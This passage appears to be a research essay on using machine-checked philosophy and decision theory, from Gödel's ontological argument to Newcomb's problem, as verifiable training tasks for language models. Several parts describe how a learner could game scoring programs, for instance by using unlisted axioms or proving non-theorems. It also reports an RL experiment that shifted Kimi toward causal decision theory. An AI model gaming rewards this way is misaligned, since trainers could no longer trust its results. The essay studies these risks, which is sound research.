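The manuscript found among Gödel's papers defines an essence of a being as a property that entails every property the being has, but it does not require the being to have the essence. Scott added that requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that the axioms contradict one another if it is left out.

Nothing can be different from itself, so the property of being different from oneself entails every property, for the same trivial reason as before. Gödel's definition therefore makes it an essence of everything. If something at a world v has necessary existence, all its essences must have instances at every world accessible from v. Each of those worlds would then contain something different from itself, which is impossible, so no world is accessible from v.

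But necessary existence is positive, and every positive property could have an instance. So some accessible world v contains a thing with necessary existence, and by the previous paragraph no world is accessible from v. The axioms also hold at v, where they again imply that necessary existence could have an instance. That requires a world accessible from v, which is a contradiction. The derivation assumes nothing about the accessibility relation, so Gödel's axioms are inconsistent even in K.

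The theorem prover Leo-II found this contradiction during Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel-Paleo's experiments. According to Kirchner and colleagues, it reached the crucial property, being different from oneself, by blind guessing. The philosopher Robert Adams had already observed, in his introduction to Gödel's notes, that an impossible property would be an essence of everything, but he did not say that the axioms were inconsistent. Some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the missing clause, so Gödel may have forgotten it.

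Finding an inconsistency is a good training task. The model has to derive a contradiction from the axioms, which may take an unusual idea, but a proof assistant can check the derivation immediately, and people can accept the result without agreeing about God. Finding inconsistencies also matters for other rewards, because a model can earn a proof reward for any conclusion if the premises are inconsistent.

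A second task is repairing the axioms. When Benzmüller and Scott added the missing clause, Nitpick found a model with one world and one God-like being, so the contradiction was gone. But the provers could no longer show that a God-like being is possible. Gödel's manuscript has an axiom that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, with a footnote extending this to any number. A God-like being has all the positive properties, and there may be infinitely many, so combining them two at a time doesn't prove that being God-like is positive. The proof succeeds once the footnote is part of the axiom. A learner asked to supply the missing assumption could give either Gödel's footnote or Scott's A3, which states directly that being God-like is positive, and a proof assistant would accept both.

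Benzmüller and Scott also tried another repair, in which a property no longer entails every other property just because nothing can have it. The external provers reported a proof that a God-like being is possible, but Isabelle could not reconstruct it. The accompanying files, *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s Variants of the Ontological Argument (Isabelle/HOL dataset)* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2026), therefore enter that step as an axiom. The files mark the gap, but a scoring program that only checked whether Isabelle accepts them would not detect it. The program would also need to check that the files use only the axioms the problem allowed.

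### Every truth becomes necessary

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that every truth is necessary, which many philosophers reject. Suppose it is raining in Paris. A God-like being then has the property of being such that it is raining in Paris. Being God-like is its essence and entails all its properties, so at every accessible world, if anything is God-like, it is raining in Paris. Every accessible world contains a God-like being, so it is necessarily raining in Paris.

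The same argument works for any truth, so nothing could have been different from how it is. This result is known as modal collapse, and on a natural reading it means that nobody could have acted otherwise. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel derived it by hand, and provers later confirmed it. *Computer-supported Analysis of Positive Properties, Ultrafilters and Modal Collapse* (Benzmüller and Fuenmayor, 2019) reports that Isabelle had to be guided through this proof, which was rarely necessary elsewhere.

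Several philosophers have changed the axioms to avoid the collapse. C. Anthony Anderson keeps only half of A1, so a property and its negation cannot both be positive, but it is possible that neither is. He also redefines a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones, and a being's essence as a property that entails exactly that being's necessary properties. If it might not have been raining in Paris, then being such that it is raining in Paris is not a necessary property of anything. An essence therefore no longer entails it, and the derivation of the collapse fails.

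Melvin Fitting keeps A1 but applies "positive" to a property's extension, the set of things that have it, rather than to the property itself. If it is raining in Paris, everything has the property of being such that it is raining in Paris, so that property's extension is the set of everything. A being can belong to that set at another world even if it is not raining in Paris there. Kirchner and colleagues use honesty to illustrate an odd result of this change. If honesty counts as positive in Fitting's sense, an honest person could not have failed to be honest.

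Benzmüller and Fuenmayor checked that a God-like being still necessarily exists on both versions, and that KB is still enough to prove it. For each version, Nitpick found a countermodel to modal collapse with two worlds and one being. A trainer could set this as a repair problem, asking the learner to change the axioms so that the main conclusion still has a proof and modal collapse has a countermodel. A program can check both conditions, but not whether the new definition of God-like still describes anything a believer would recognize, and a learner could exploit that.

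Computer checking also revealed a connection between Anderson's and Fitting's versions, which look quite different on paper. The connection involves ultrafilters. An ultrafilter is a family of sets that contains the set of everything but not the empty set, every set that includes one of its members, the overlap of any two members, and either each set or its complement. In Scott's version, the positive properties form an ultrafilter. In Anderson's they do not, but they do if each property is replaced by its extension at a given world, meaning the set of things that have it there, and that set is held fixed at all other worlds. Fitting's positive sets also form an ultrafilter. Benzmüller and Fuenmayor conclude that one can avoid modal collapse by requiring only the extensions to form an ultrafilter.

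### Dropping axioms

The ultrafilter result led to shorter arguments. Benzmüller (2020), in *A (Simplified) Supreme Being Necessarily Exists, says the Computer*, first made it an axiom that the positive properties form an ultrafilter. He could then drop A1, A4 and A5 along with the definitions of essence and necessary existence. He went on to find that he did not need the condition about complements either. He was left with three axioms:

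- Being different from oneself is not positive.
- Whatever a positive property entails is positive, even if the entailment holds only at the world in question.
- The conjunction of any collection of positive properties is positive.

These axioms imply that a God-like being necessarily exists, even in K. Nitpick found countermodels to modal collapse and to the claim that there is at most one God-like being. It also showed that A1, A4 and A5 do not follow from the new axioms, so Benzmüller had removed them rather than restated them.

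Scott's A3 can replace the axiom about conjunctions. The resulting argument is so short that its core fits in a few lines of Lean, here for a single world:

```
example (Thing : Type) (P : (Thing → Prop) → Prop) (God : Thing → Prop)
    (a1 : ¬ P (fun x => x ≠ x))
    (a2 : ∀ X Y : Thing → Prop, P X → (∀ z, X z → Y z) → P Y)
    (a3 : P God) :
    ∃ x, God x :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun h =>
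    a1 (a2 God (fun x => x ≠ x) a3 (fun z gz => (h ⟨z, gz⟩).elim))
```

Suppose nothing is God-like. Then, trivially, every God-like thing is different from itself. So being God-like entails being different from oneself, which makes the latter property positive and contradicts a1. Therefore something is God-like. Since the axioms hold at every world, the same proof works at every world, so a God-like being necessarily exists.

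The proof never uses the definition of God-like, so it would also show that unicorns exist if we assumed that being a unicorn is positive. Under the other two axioms, a property can be positive only if something has it. A person who doubts that God exists therefore has at least as much reason to doubt that being God-like is positive in this sense. Scott's original axioms, by contrast, allow a positive property to have no instances in the actual world as long as it could have some.

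Benzmüller himself asks whether the simplified theory is still what Gödel had in mind. He also asks whether entailment should require one concept to contain another, so that an empty property would not entail everything.

Dropping an axiom is easy to score. The learner proves the conclusion from fewer premises and gives a countermodel for each remaining premise, showing that the conclusion does not follow without it. But a reward for the shortest list of premises would favour arguments like this one, where the conclusion rests almost entirely on a single premise. A reader learns more from the longer version about what someone has to believe to accept the conclusion.

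### Anselm's argument and Zalta's abstract objects

Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta got a similar result with Anselm's argument, which they had reconstructed with three premises. When they gave it to Prover9, an automated prover for first-order logic, they found that one premise was enough. In plain English, the premise is that if the being than which nothing greater can be conceived does not exist, then something greater than it can be conceived. That would contradict the description of the being, so, given the premise, the being exists.

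Anselm also needs the claim that there is, at least in thought, a being than which nothing greater can be conceived. One objection is that the simplified version still assumes this without listing it as a premise. In Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic, a statement that one thing is greater than another is true only if both expressions refer to something. The premise therefore implies that Anselm's phrase refers to something once one supposes that the being does not exist.

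Another objection is that the argument is circular. If the being exists, the "if" part of the premise is false, which makes the premise true. The conclusion therefore implies the premise, and since the premise also implies the conclusion, the two are logically equivalent. A program can test for this kind of circularity by trying to prove each premise from the conclusion. The simplification is logically correct but may help Anselm's critics more than his defenders. Others have studied Anselm's argument in different proof assistants, including John Rushby in PVS and Ben Blumson in Isabelle.

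Branden Fitelson and Zalta also found an error in a published exercise when they formalized it in Prover9. The exercise, which Francis Jeffry Pelletier and Zalta had left for readers, was to prove a theorem about Plato's Forms. The corresponding training task is to refute a false theorem. Trainers should include such problems because a model trained only on provable claims gets no reward for detecting false ones.

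The most ambitious project formalizes a whole theory, Zalta's theory of abstract objects such as numbers, fictional characters and possible worlds. The theory distinguishes two ways of having a property, exemplifying it and encoding it. A living detective exemplifies being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes, who is a detective only in the stories, encodes that property without exemplifying it. For any condition on properties, the theory provides an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

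Allowing so many abstract objects risks a paradox. Call a thing mismatched if it encodes some property that it does not exemplify. Now take the abstract object that encodes being mismatched and nothing else. If it is mismatched, it fails to exemplify some property that it encodes. The only property it encodes is being mismatched, so it is not mismatched. But if it is not mismatched, it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it is mismatched.

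Zalta knew about this and had written the theory's grammar to exclude properties such as being mismatched. Daniel Kirchner found a gap when he formalized the theory in Isabelle/HOL. The grammar forbade defining a property directly in terms of encoding, but it allowed phrases of the form "the thing such that...", which could mention encoding and so bring the paradox back. Kirchner and colleagues repaired the theory by allowing every expression for a property but no longer assuming that each one refers to a property. "Being mismatched" is now grammatical but refers to no property. The computer work changed the philosophical theory itself, and it again suggests the task of finding an inconsistency and repairing it.

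The project also shows how a checker can certify too much. The embedding represents the theory with a particular mathematical model, and some statements may be true in the model without following from the theory's axioms. This is not a problem for Gödel's argument, because completeness results guarantee that the model and the logic agree, but nobody has proved such a result for Zalta's theory. Kirchner therefore derived the theory's axioms and rules from the model, then used only those in his proofs. If a reward were based directly on the model, a learner could earn it by proving statements that are not theorems of the theory.

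### Effects on the debate about God

Computer checking has made the debate more precise. Defenders of the argument can no longer use the axioms in Gödel's manuscript and must say which repair they adopt, while the objection that the argument depends on S5 has been ruled out. Kirchner and colleagues report that provers also helped clarify a dispute between Anderson and the logician Petr Hájek about later versions. Confirming that Scott's argument is valid probably changed fewer minds, since philosophers already had his proof on paper.

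Critics can also use the checked proofs. Anyone who accepts the logic and is sure that it could have been dry in Paris today now has a verified proof that at least one of Scott's axioms is false. Sobel had made this point without a computer. However, the philosopher Srećko Kovač argues that Gödel wanted modal collapse, and Benzmüller and Scott consider that reading reasonable.

None of this settles whether the axioms are true. A1 requires that either having an even number of hairs or not having an even number be positive, and it is hard to see why either should be. A3 rules out the view that God is impossible, because with A1 and A2 it implies that a God-like being could exist. Benzmüller and Scott write that people still disagree about whether Gödel's postulates are convincing.

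One of Benzmüller and Scott's experiments shows that the proofs use little of the usual meaning of "positive". Gödel's axioms imply that nothing has all the non-positive properties, because one of them is being different from oneself. But when they write the axioms for non-positive properties instead, Isabelle verifies that a being with all of those properties necessarily exists. They call this being Evil-like. It has exactly the same properties as Gödel's God-like being, because the change only swaps the labels "positive" and "non-positive".

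### How much formalized philosophy exists

Philosophers have produced far less formalized material than mathematicians. Kirchner and colleagues, Benzmüller, and Benzmüller and Scott together mention about fourteen philosophical theories or arguments that someone has studied with a prover. Ten are ontological arguments: those of Anselm, Leibniz, Gödel, Scott, Anderson, Hájek, Fitting, Frode Bjørdal and E. J. Lowe, and Benzmüller's simplified version. The other four are Zalta's theory of abstract objects and its applications to possible worlds, Plato's Forms and Leibniz's theory of concepts. The Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs, contains at least four entries on Gödel's argument alone.

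These papers are not meant as a full survey of the field, and they leave out most work on machine-checked ethics. The total is probably a few dozen theories, and almost certainly not thousands. That is far too few to train on directly, compared with the millions of problems in the synthetic logic datasets in the previous section. The theories are also narrow in subject, mainly covering God and abstract objects.

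Each theory can produce many problems, though. The dataset by Benzmüller and Scott consists of thirty files that vary the definitions, the logic and the meaning of "every". It labels many statements as proved or refuted and some as open. One could vary Scott's argument further by keeping any subset of its five axioms (32 choices), using any of the five modal systems from the previous section, including or omitting the clause in the definition of essence, and choosing among three readings of "every" and "some". That gives 960 versions, and for each one a learner could be asked whether the conclusion follows. Benzmüller has proposed using his own problems as a benchmark for automated provers.

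Many of these versions would be nearly identical, and the provers might fail to settle some of them. The original files are public, so a language model may have seen the answers before training starts. Changing the axioms in ways nobody has published would make memorization less useful, but philosophers would still need to formalize arguments about other topics to add new subject matter.

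## Answers relative to a theory: formal decision theory

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when the outcome is uncertain. It offers new subject matter, and because its main theories are formulas, changing the numbers is enough to make a new problem. Philosophers disagree about which formula is right.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor, who is right 99% of the time whichever choice people make, guessed what you would do. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box after guessing that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

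| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a formula for each. For an act A and two possible states of the world, S₁ and S₂, the act's value is

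EDT: P(S₁ | A) · D(S₁, A) + P(S₂ | A) · D(S₂, A)

CDT: P(S₁) · D(S₁, A) + P(S₂) · D(S₂, A)

D is how desirable the outcome is. P(S₁ | A) is the probability of the first state given that you perform A, and P(S₁) is its probability without that information. The formulas differ only in whether they use the conditional or the unconditional probability.

On EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the opaque box contains the million, so its value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so its value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

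On CDT, your choice can't change what the predictor did yesterday, so the probability that the box is full is the same for both acts. Call it q. One box is worth $1,000,000q. Two boxes are worth $1,001,000q + $1,000(1 − q), which is $1,000,000q + $1,000. CDT therefore recommends both boxes, by exactly $1,000, whatever q is. Lean can check this for every whole percentage at once:

```
example (p : Int) :
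    p * 1001000 + (100 - p) * 1000 = p * 1000000 + 100 * 1000 := by
  omega
```

Here p is the percent chance that the box is full. The amounts are multiplied by 100 to avoid fractions, and "omega" is a built-in procedure for whole-number arithmetic.

A program can also find where a recommendation changes. Let g be the difference between the chance that the box is full if you take one box and the chance that it is full if you take both. Under EDT, taking one box is worth $1,000,000g − $1,000 more than taking both. With a 99% predictor, g is 0.98 and the difference is $979,000. The difference falls to zero when g is 0.001, which means the predictor is right 50.05% of the time. At 50.04%, EDT recommends taking both boxes. A model that has memorized "EDT takes one box" would get that question wrong, so varying the numbers makes a better exercise than using the standard story.

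### Which theory is right

Supporters of one-boxing point out that one-boxers leave with about $990,000 on average and two-boxers with about $11,000. Supporters of CDT accept these figures, which anyone can confirm with a simulation, but reply that the predictor offered the one-boxers better boxes. Whatever the boxes contain, a person facing them gets $1,000 more by taking both, and a friend who could see inside would always advise doing so. A more careful simulation would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by how well people who make it usually do or by what it adds to a situation that already exists.

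In a standard objection to EDT, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but some people have a lesion that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then evidence that a person has the lesion and is more likely to get cancer. EDT seems to recommend giving up smoking for this reason, even though it is a harmless pleasure in this case and giving it up wouldn't prevent cancer.

Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion leads to smoking by causing a desire to smoke. Someone who has already noticed the desire learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking, so EDT permits them to smoke. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after an imagined tickle that reveals the hidden state before the agent acts. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey extended it to Newcomb's problem, arguing that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational person's choice must work through that person's beliefs and desires.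 If she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes.

Huttegger examines whether this works when deliberation is gradual. In Brian Skyrms' model, the agent starts undecided and moves towards whichever act looks better by EDT's formula. While she is undecided, her choice would still be informative, so one-boxing looks better and she moves towards it. As she becomes more certain of what she will do, she knows more about herself and the gap g shrinks towards zero. Once g falls below 0.001, two-boxing looks better and she moves back towards it. She therefore settles close to one-boxing, with a small chance of taking both. If she starts out nearly certain that she will take both, she ends up doing so.

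Huttegger changes one of Skyrms' assumptions and constructs models in which deliberation leads EDT to agree with CDT. In his account, the two theories conflict only when someone expects not to be fully effective as an agent. Whether Eells and Jeffrey are right matters for an answer key, because "What does EDT recommend in Newcomb's problem?" has a checkable answer only if the problem states what the agent knows about herself and how deliberation changes that knowledge. A trainer can avoid this difficulty by supplying the probabilities directly, as in the calculation above, but doing so leaves out a serious part of the philosophical debate.

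### The utility theorem

Both formulas multiply the desirability of outcomes by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a person whose preferences meet a few conditions must rank gambles in this way. Julian Parsert and Cezary Kaliszyk proved the theorem in Isabelle in 2018 and published the proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs. The conditions concern lotteries, which give each outcome a stated probability:

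- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

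A person's preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always ranks lotteries by their average utility. To find the utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Suppose the best outcome is a free trip to Rome, the worst is a night in hospital, and the person considers a weekend at home exactly as good as a 70% chance of Rome and a 30% chance of hospital. The weekend then has utility 0.7. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with an equally good mixture of Rome and hospital, so the person prefers the lottery with the larger total chance of Rome.

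The theorem makes it possible to check whether some sets of preferences fit its axioms. In an example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If u(1), u(5) and u(0) are the utilities of $1 million, $5 million and nothing, the first preference requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utilities fit both, and a program can prove this. Some philosophers and economists conclude that these people are irrational and others that independence is too strong, but the Isabelle proof is correct either way.

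The theorem also doesn't help to choose between EDT and CDT, because it takes the lotteries as given. Someone who ranks lotteries by average utility still has to decide which lottery an act amounts to. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is a lottery with a 99% chance of the million on EDT, but on CDT its chance of the million is q, the same as for two-boxing.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

A prediction or a copy's choice is something that your own choice gives evidence about without causing it. Choices of this kind are called Newcomb-like problems, and one of them is the prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, with these points for the first player:

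| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

In effect, a cooperator gives up 1 point so that the other player gets 2. Defecting earns 1 point more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 0 each and two cooperators get 1 each.

The players can also be computer programs that can read each other's code. If each program simulates the other to see what it will do, neither simulation ends. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihály Bárász and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that instead searches for a proof, in a fixed system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

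When two FairBots meet, it looks as though both might search in vain and defect. Löb's theorem excludes this. Write □C for "the system proves C". The theorem states that if the system proves "if □C, then C", it also proves C. Let A mean that the first program cooperates and B that the second does. From the code, the system can prove that A is true exactly when □B is, and that B is true exactly when □A is. The argument then goes as follows:

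1. Let C be "A and B", and suppose □C.
2. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B, so □A and □B.
3. Since □B, the first program cooperates. Since □A, so does the second. So C is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only facts the system can prove, so the system proves "if □C, then C".
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves C.
6. Each program can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

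The theorem has a short proof. In arithmetic, one can construct a sentence L equivalent to "if □L, then C". If the system proves L, it also proves □L, and from these two it proves C, so □L implies □C. Given "if □C, then C", it follows that □L implies C. This is equivalent to L, so the system proves L. It then proves □L, and therefore C.

No other program can do better against FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate. If the system proves nothing false, no program can defect against a cooperating FairBot, so 1 point is the most any program can get. Step 6 assumes the programs have enough time to find the proofs. Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited search.

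A grader can compute the result of a match without searching for these proofs, because the logic of "the system proves" is a modal logic and, like the propositional systems described earlier, is decidable. The computation runs in stages, and each program's actual choice is the one that persists. At stage 0, every statement counts as provable. At each later stage, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every earlier stage. Two FairBots cooperate at every stage. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at stage 0, but "the opponent cooperates" is false there, so FairBot defects from stage 1 onwards. A learner could write a program for such a tournament and receive a score with no human involved.

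The score would again depend on choices that philosophers have to make. FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone, so it earns 1 point when it could have earned 2. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that exploits such an opponent and still cooperates with FairBot. Whether PrudentBot is better depends on which opponents it meets and whether exploiting them is acceptable. These results don't favour EDT either, because a follower of CDT can also submit FairBot. The opponent reads the code, so the choice of program affects what the opponent does.

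### Capability and attitude questions

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) tests language models on Newcomb-like problems. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it has 537 multiple-choice questions. 407 are capability questions, which have one answer that all informed parties accept. For example, someone who rejects EDT can still agree that it recommends taking one box when the predictor is 99% accurate. The other 130 are attitude questions, on which informed experts disagree, such as whether to take one box. These don't count toward a model's score, and researchers use them to record which theory the model favours.

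The decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the DTBench questions himself, and Emery Cooper, another specialist, independently checked every answer. DTBench therefore relies on an answer key, the weakest of the four kinds of check, though this key was carefully made. Random guessing scores 40%, so training on the questions would reward many lucky guesses. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly in August 2026, and they expect that a perfect or nearly perfect score is possible. Fable 5 missed about eight questions, so training on DTBench would change a model at that level very little.

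Oesterheld and colleagues reported in 2024, when they introduced the questions, that models with higher capability scores also tended to be more sympathetic to EDT. Later models have continued to move away from CDT. This correlation doesn't establish that a better understanding of decision theory leads to EDT, because the stronger models also had different training data and came from different companies.

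The attitude score is also imprecise. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper reviewed the answers on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of them were to questions that also measure something other than a preference between the theories. In one question, an AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will learn to behave more as CDT recommends than as EDT does, and Opus 4.7 has to say whether the assistant must warn her. It answered "no" all four times, which the benchmark counts as the CDT answer. But a supporter of EDT could easily give the same answer, for instance because the user hadn't asked for any particular decision theory. Including these questions therefore understates Opus 4.7's sympathy for EDT.

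Cooper found 17 other answers that departed from EDT. In one, about a case like the smoking lesion, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, while EDT with the tickle defence recommends the equivalent of smoking. That answer looks more like the simple version of EDT that critics attack than like support for CDT.

### Training a model against copies of itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes a 2026 experiment that tested whether training on a game could change a model's views on decision theory. The experimenters used reinforcement learning (RL) to train Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself.

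They wrote 32 prompts, and in each they told the model that the other player was another instance with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same instructions. In one, two market stalls must each decide before a fair opens whether to keep the standard price or slash it. Others were more abstract. For example, the model had to write a haiku, and the program checked only whether it mentioned a river. None of the prompts contained words such as "prisoner", "defect" or "decision theory", but Kimi still reliably recognized the game.

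At each step the model answered every prompt 16 times. A program scored each answer by its average points against the other 15 answers to the same prompt, and a variant of group relative policy optimization then compared each score with the mean for that prompt. Training ran for 70 steps, or 35,840 answers, by which point the model's behaviour had stopped changing.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate. A cooperator is paired with 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, so it scores (11 × 1 + 4 × (−1)) / 15 = 0.47. A defector is paired with 12 cooperators and 3 defectors, so it scores (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.60. The group mean is (12 × 0.47 + 4 × 1.60) / 16 = 0.75. Each cooperating answer scores 0.28 below the mean and each defecting answer 0.85 above it, so training shifts probability from cooperation to defection.

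With these payoffs, a defector scores 17/15, or about 1.13, more than a cooperator in the same group, whatever the mixture. The group's mean score equals the share who cooperate, since every cooperator gives up 1 point and adds 2 to the others' total. A group of 16 cooperators therefore averages 1, and a group of 16 defectors averages 0. Training raises the chance of defecting at every mixture and so drives the mean score down to zero. In the transcripts for the market stalls, the model held its price at steps 1 and 35 because a copy would make the same choice. At step 70 it slashed the price because doing so earns more whatever the other stall does.

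On half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2, so some defection benefits the group. With 12 cooperators of 16, a defector scores 8 and the group mean is 2.35, well above the 1 point that each player gets when everyone cooperates. In a large group, the mean is highest when about 56% cooperate. But training keeps rewarding defection past that point, until nobody cooperates and everyone scores zero.

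After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory, over 1,000 samples. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. This was a net shift of about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT. The change spread well beyond the game in the training prompts. Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating is best if everyone else does) and 3 were abstract.

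The effect of training also depended on wording. Kimi agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational in none of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when the experimenters asked whether the internet forum LessWrong, whose users mostly favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, Kimi answered "no" all 20 times both before and after training. In answering this second question, the trained model usually reasoned its way to the conclusion that cooperation was rational. A person with a settled belief in CDT would have answered both questions the same way.

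### How much the experiment shows

The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They simplified the setting and chose a design that made the effect easy to observe. They think it very unlikely that companies train their models on games that mirror the twin prisoner's dilemma so directly, and that the pressure towards CDT in ordinary multi-agent training may be much weaker and noisier. A company might also easily override the effect by training for the attitudes it wants. But multi-agent training could run for far more than 70 steps in total. They have no good estimate of the effect's size in commercial training.

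The result also comes from a single model. An earlier trial run gave broadly similar results, but it is weak confirmation because the experimenters changed the prompts partway through.

What Kimi learned is less clear than the headline suggests, because CDT isn't the only theory that can recommend defection here. What EDT recommends depends on how uncertain the model is about its own habits. Two copies have the same probability of cooperating but can still make different choices, as two throws of the same bent coin can. If the model is unsure what that probability is, its own choice is evidence about it:

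| What the model believes about its chance of cooperating | Expected points for cooperating | Expected points for defecting | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 0% or 100%, but unclear which | 1 | 0 | Cooperating |
| Every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 0.33 | 0.67 | Defecting |
| It is exactly 50% | 0 | 1 | Defecting |

In the second row, cooperating raises the copy's expected chance of cooperating to two thirds, and defecting lowers it to one third. This difference is too small to make up for the payoff lost by cooperating. The third row would apply to a model that had studied its own behaviour closely, and defecting would be the right choice under both theories.

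One commenter on the experiment suggested that Kimi moved towards CDT partly because the texts it learned from associate CDT with defecting. Another doubted that such questions reveal a model's real view, since a model may give the answer the user seems to want. Before training, when Kimi opposed CDT, it mostly favoured functional decision theory and its relatives rather than EDT. Under functional decision theory, you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever it runs, including in copies and predictions of you. DTBench has no separate category for this theory.

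### Rewards that look neutral

The training in this experiment evaluates each answer by CDT's standard, although the reward is only a program's count of points in a game and nobody grades an argument or mentions a theory. The training compares each answer with others from the same group while holding those others fixed, so it measures what one answer gains by defecting when the copies do not change. Bell and colleagues had already proved a related result in 2021 for learning agents that estimate the value of each act and explore enough. In environments where rewards depend on the agent's general policy as well as on its act, such agents can settle only on behaviour characteristic of CDT.

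The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* gives a version in which a model takes one box with probability p, and its reward is 10p, minus 1 if it takes one box on that attempt. The term 10p represents a predictor who knows the model's tendencies. All the attempts in a group come from the same model, so p is the same for all of them and cancels out of the comparison. That leaves only the 1 point deducted for one-boxing, so training makes one-boxing rarer. If p starts at 0.9 and ends near zero, the model's average reward falls from 8.1 to almost nothing.

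A different training method can reverse the result without changing any payoffs. Suppose the trainer makes many slightly altered versions of a model, lets each play against copies of itself, and keeps the versions with the highest average payoff. In the game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, a version that always cooperates averages 1 and a version that always defects averages 0, so selection favours cooperation. This method compares whole policies instead of single acts, which is closer to how supporters of one-boxing compare people. Even with a checkable reward, the training method therefore involves a philosophical choice that someone who inspects only the scoring program will miss.

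Another remedy is to reward both players with their combined points. Each player then scores 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. When 12 of 16 answers cooperate, a cooperating answer scores 1.73 on average and a defecting one 0.80, so cooperation grows. This doesn't amount to training in EDT, because each act of cooperation now directly raises the combined total by 1, so CDT recommends it too. Commenters disagreed about whether a model trained this way would become more sympathetic to theories other than CDT or would just learn to think about its developer's interests.

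The experimenters also discuss changing how the model reasons, for example by teaching it to follow the policy that would work best if all its copies followed it. With the original payoffs, the model would always cooperate, leaving no defections for training to reinforce. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomize reliably would then produce some badly judged defections, and training would reinforce them. Another option is to instruct the model to use CDT during the game, in the hope that the behaviour will depend on the instruction and stop afterwards. The experimenters warn that this instruction might instead produce the defections that training then rewards.

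A capability score would probably not have revealed the change in Kimi. After training, it still answered just under 90% of DTBench's capability questions correctly, and any decline was very slight and barely distinguishable from noise. The model could still work out what each theory recommends, but it favoured one of them more than before. A trainer who uses decision problems for reward therefore needs to ask attitude questions before and after training, even if every scored question names its theory and has an undisputed answer. The Kimi experiment didn't test training on such questions. They may well be safer, since a model earns the same reward for applying EDT correctly as for applying CDT. But if CDT's calculation were usually the easier one in a set of problems, training would unintentionally reward that way of thinking more often.

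## Answers relative to an assumption: probability puzzles about observers

CDT and EDT both start from an agent's probabilities. In some puzzles, people who agree on all the facts of a case still disagree about the probabilities, because they disagree about what you can infer from the fact that you exist or are awake now.

### Sleeping Beauty

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep. They wake her on Monday, then give her a drug that makes her forget having woken. Then they toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she sleeps until the experiment is over. If it lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows the plan, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. What credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, should she then have in heads?

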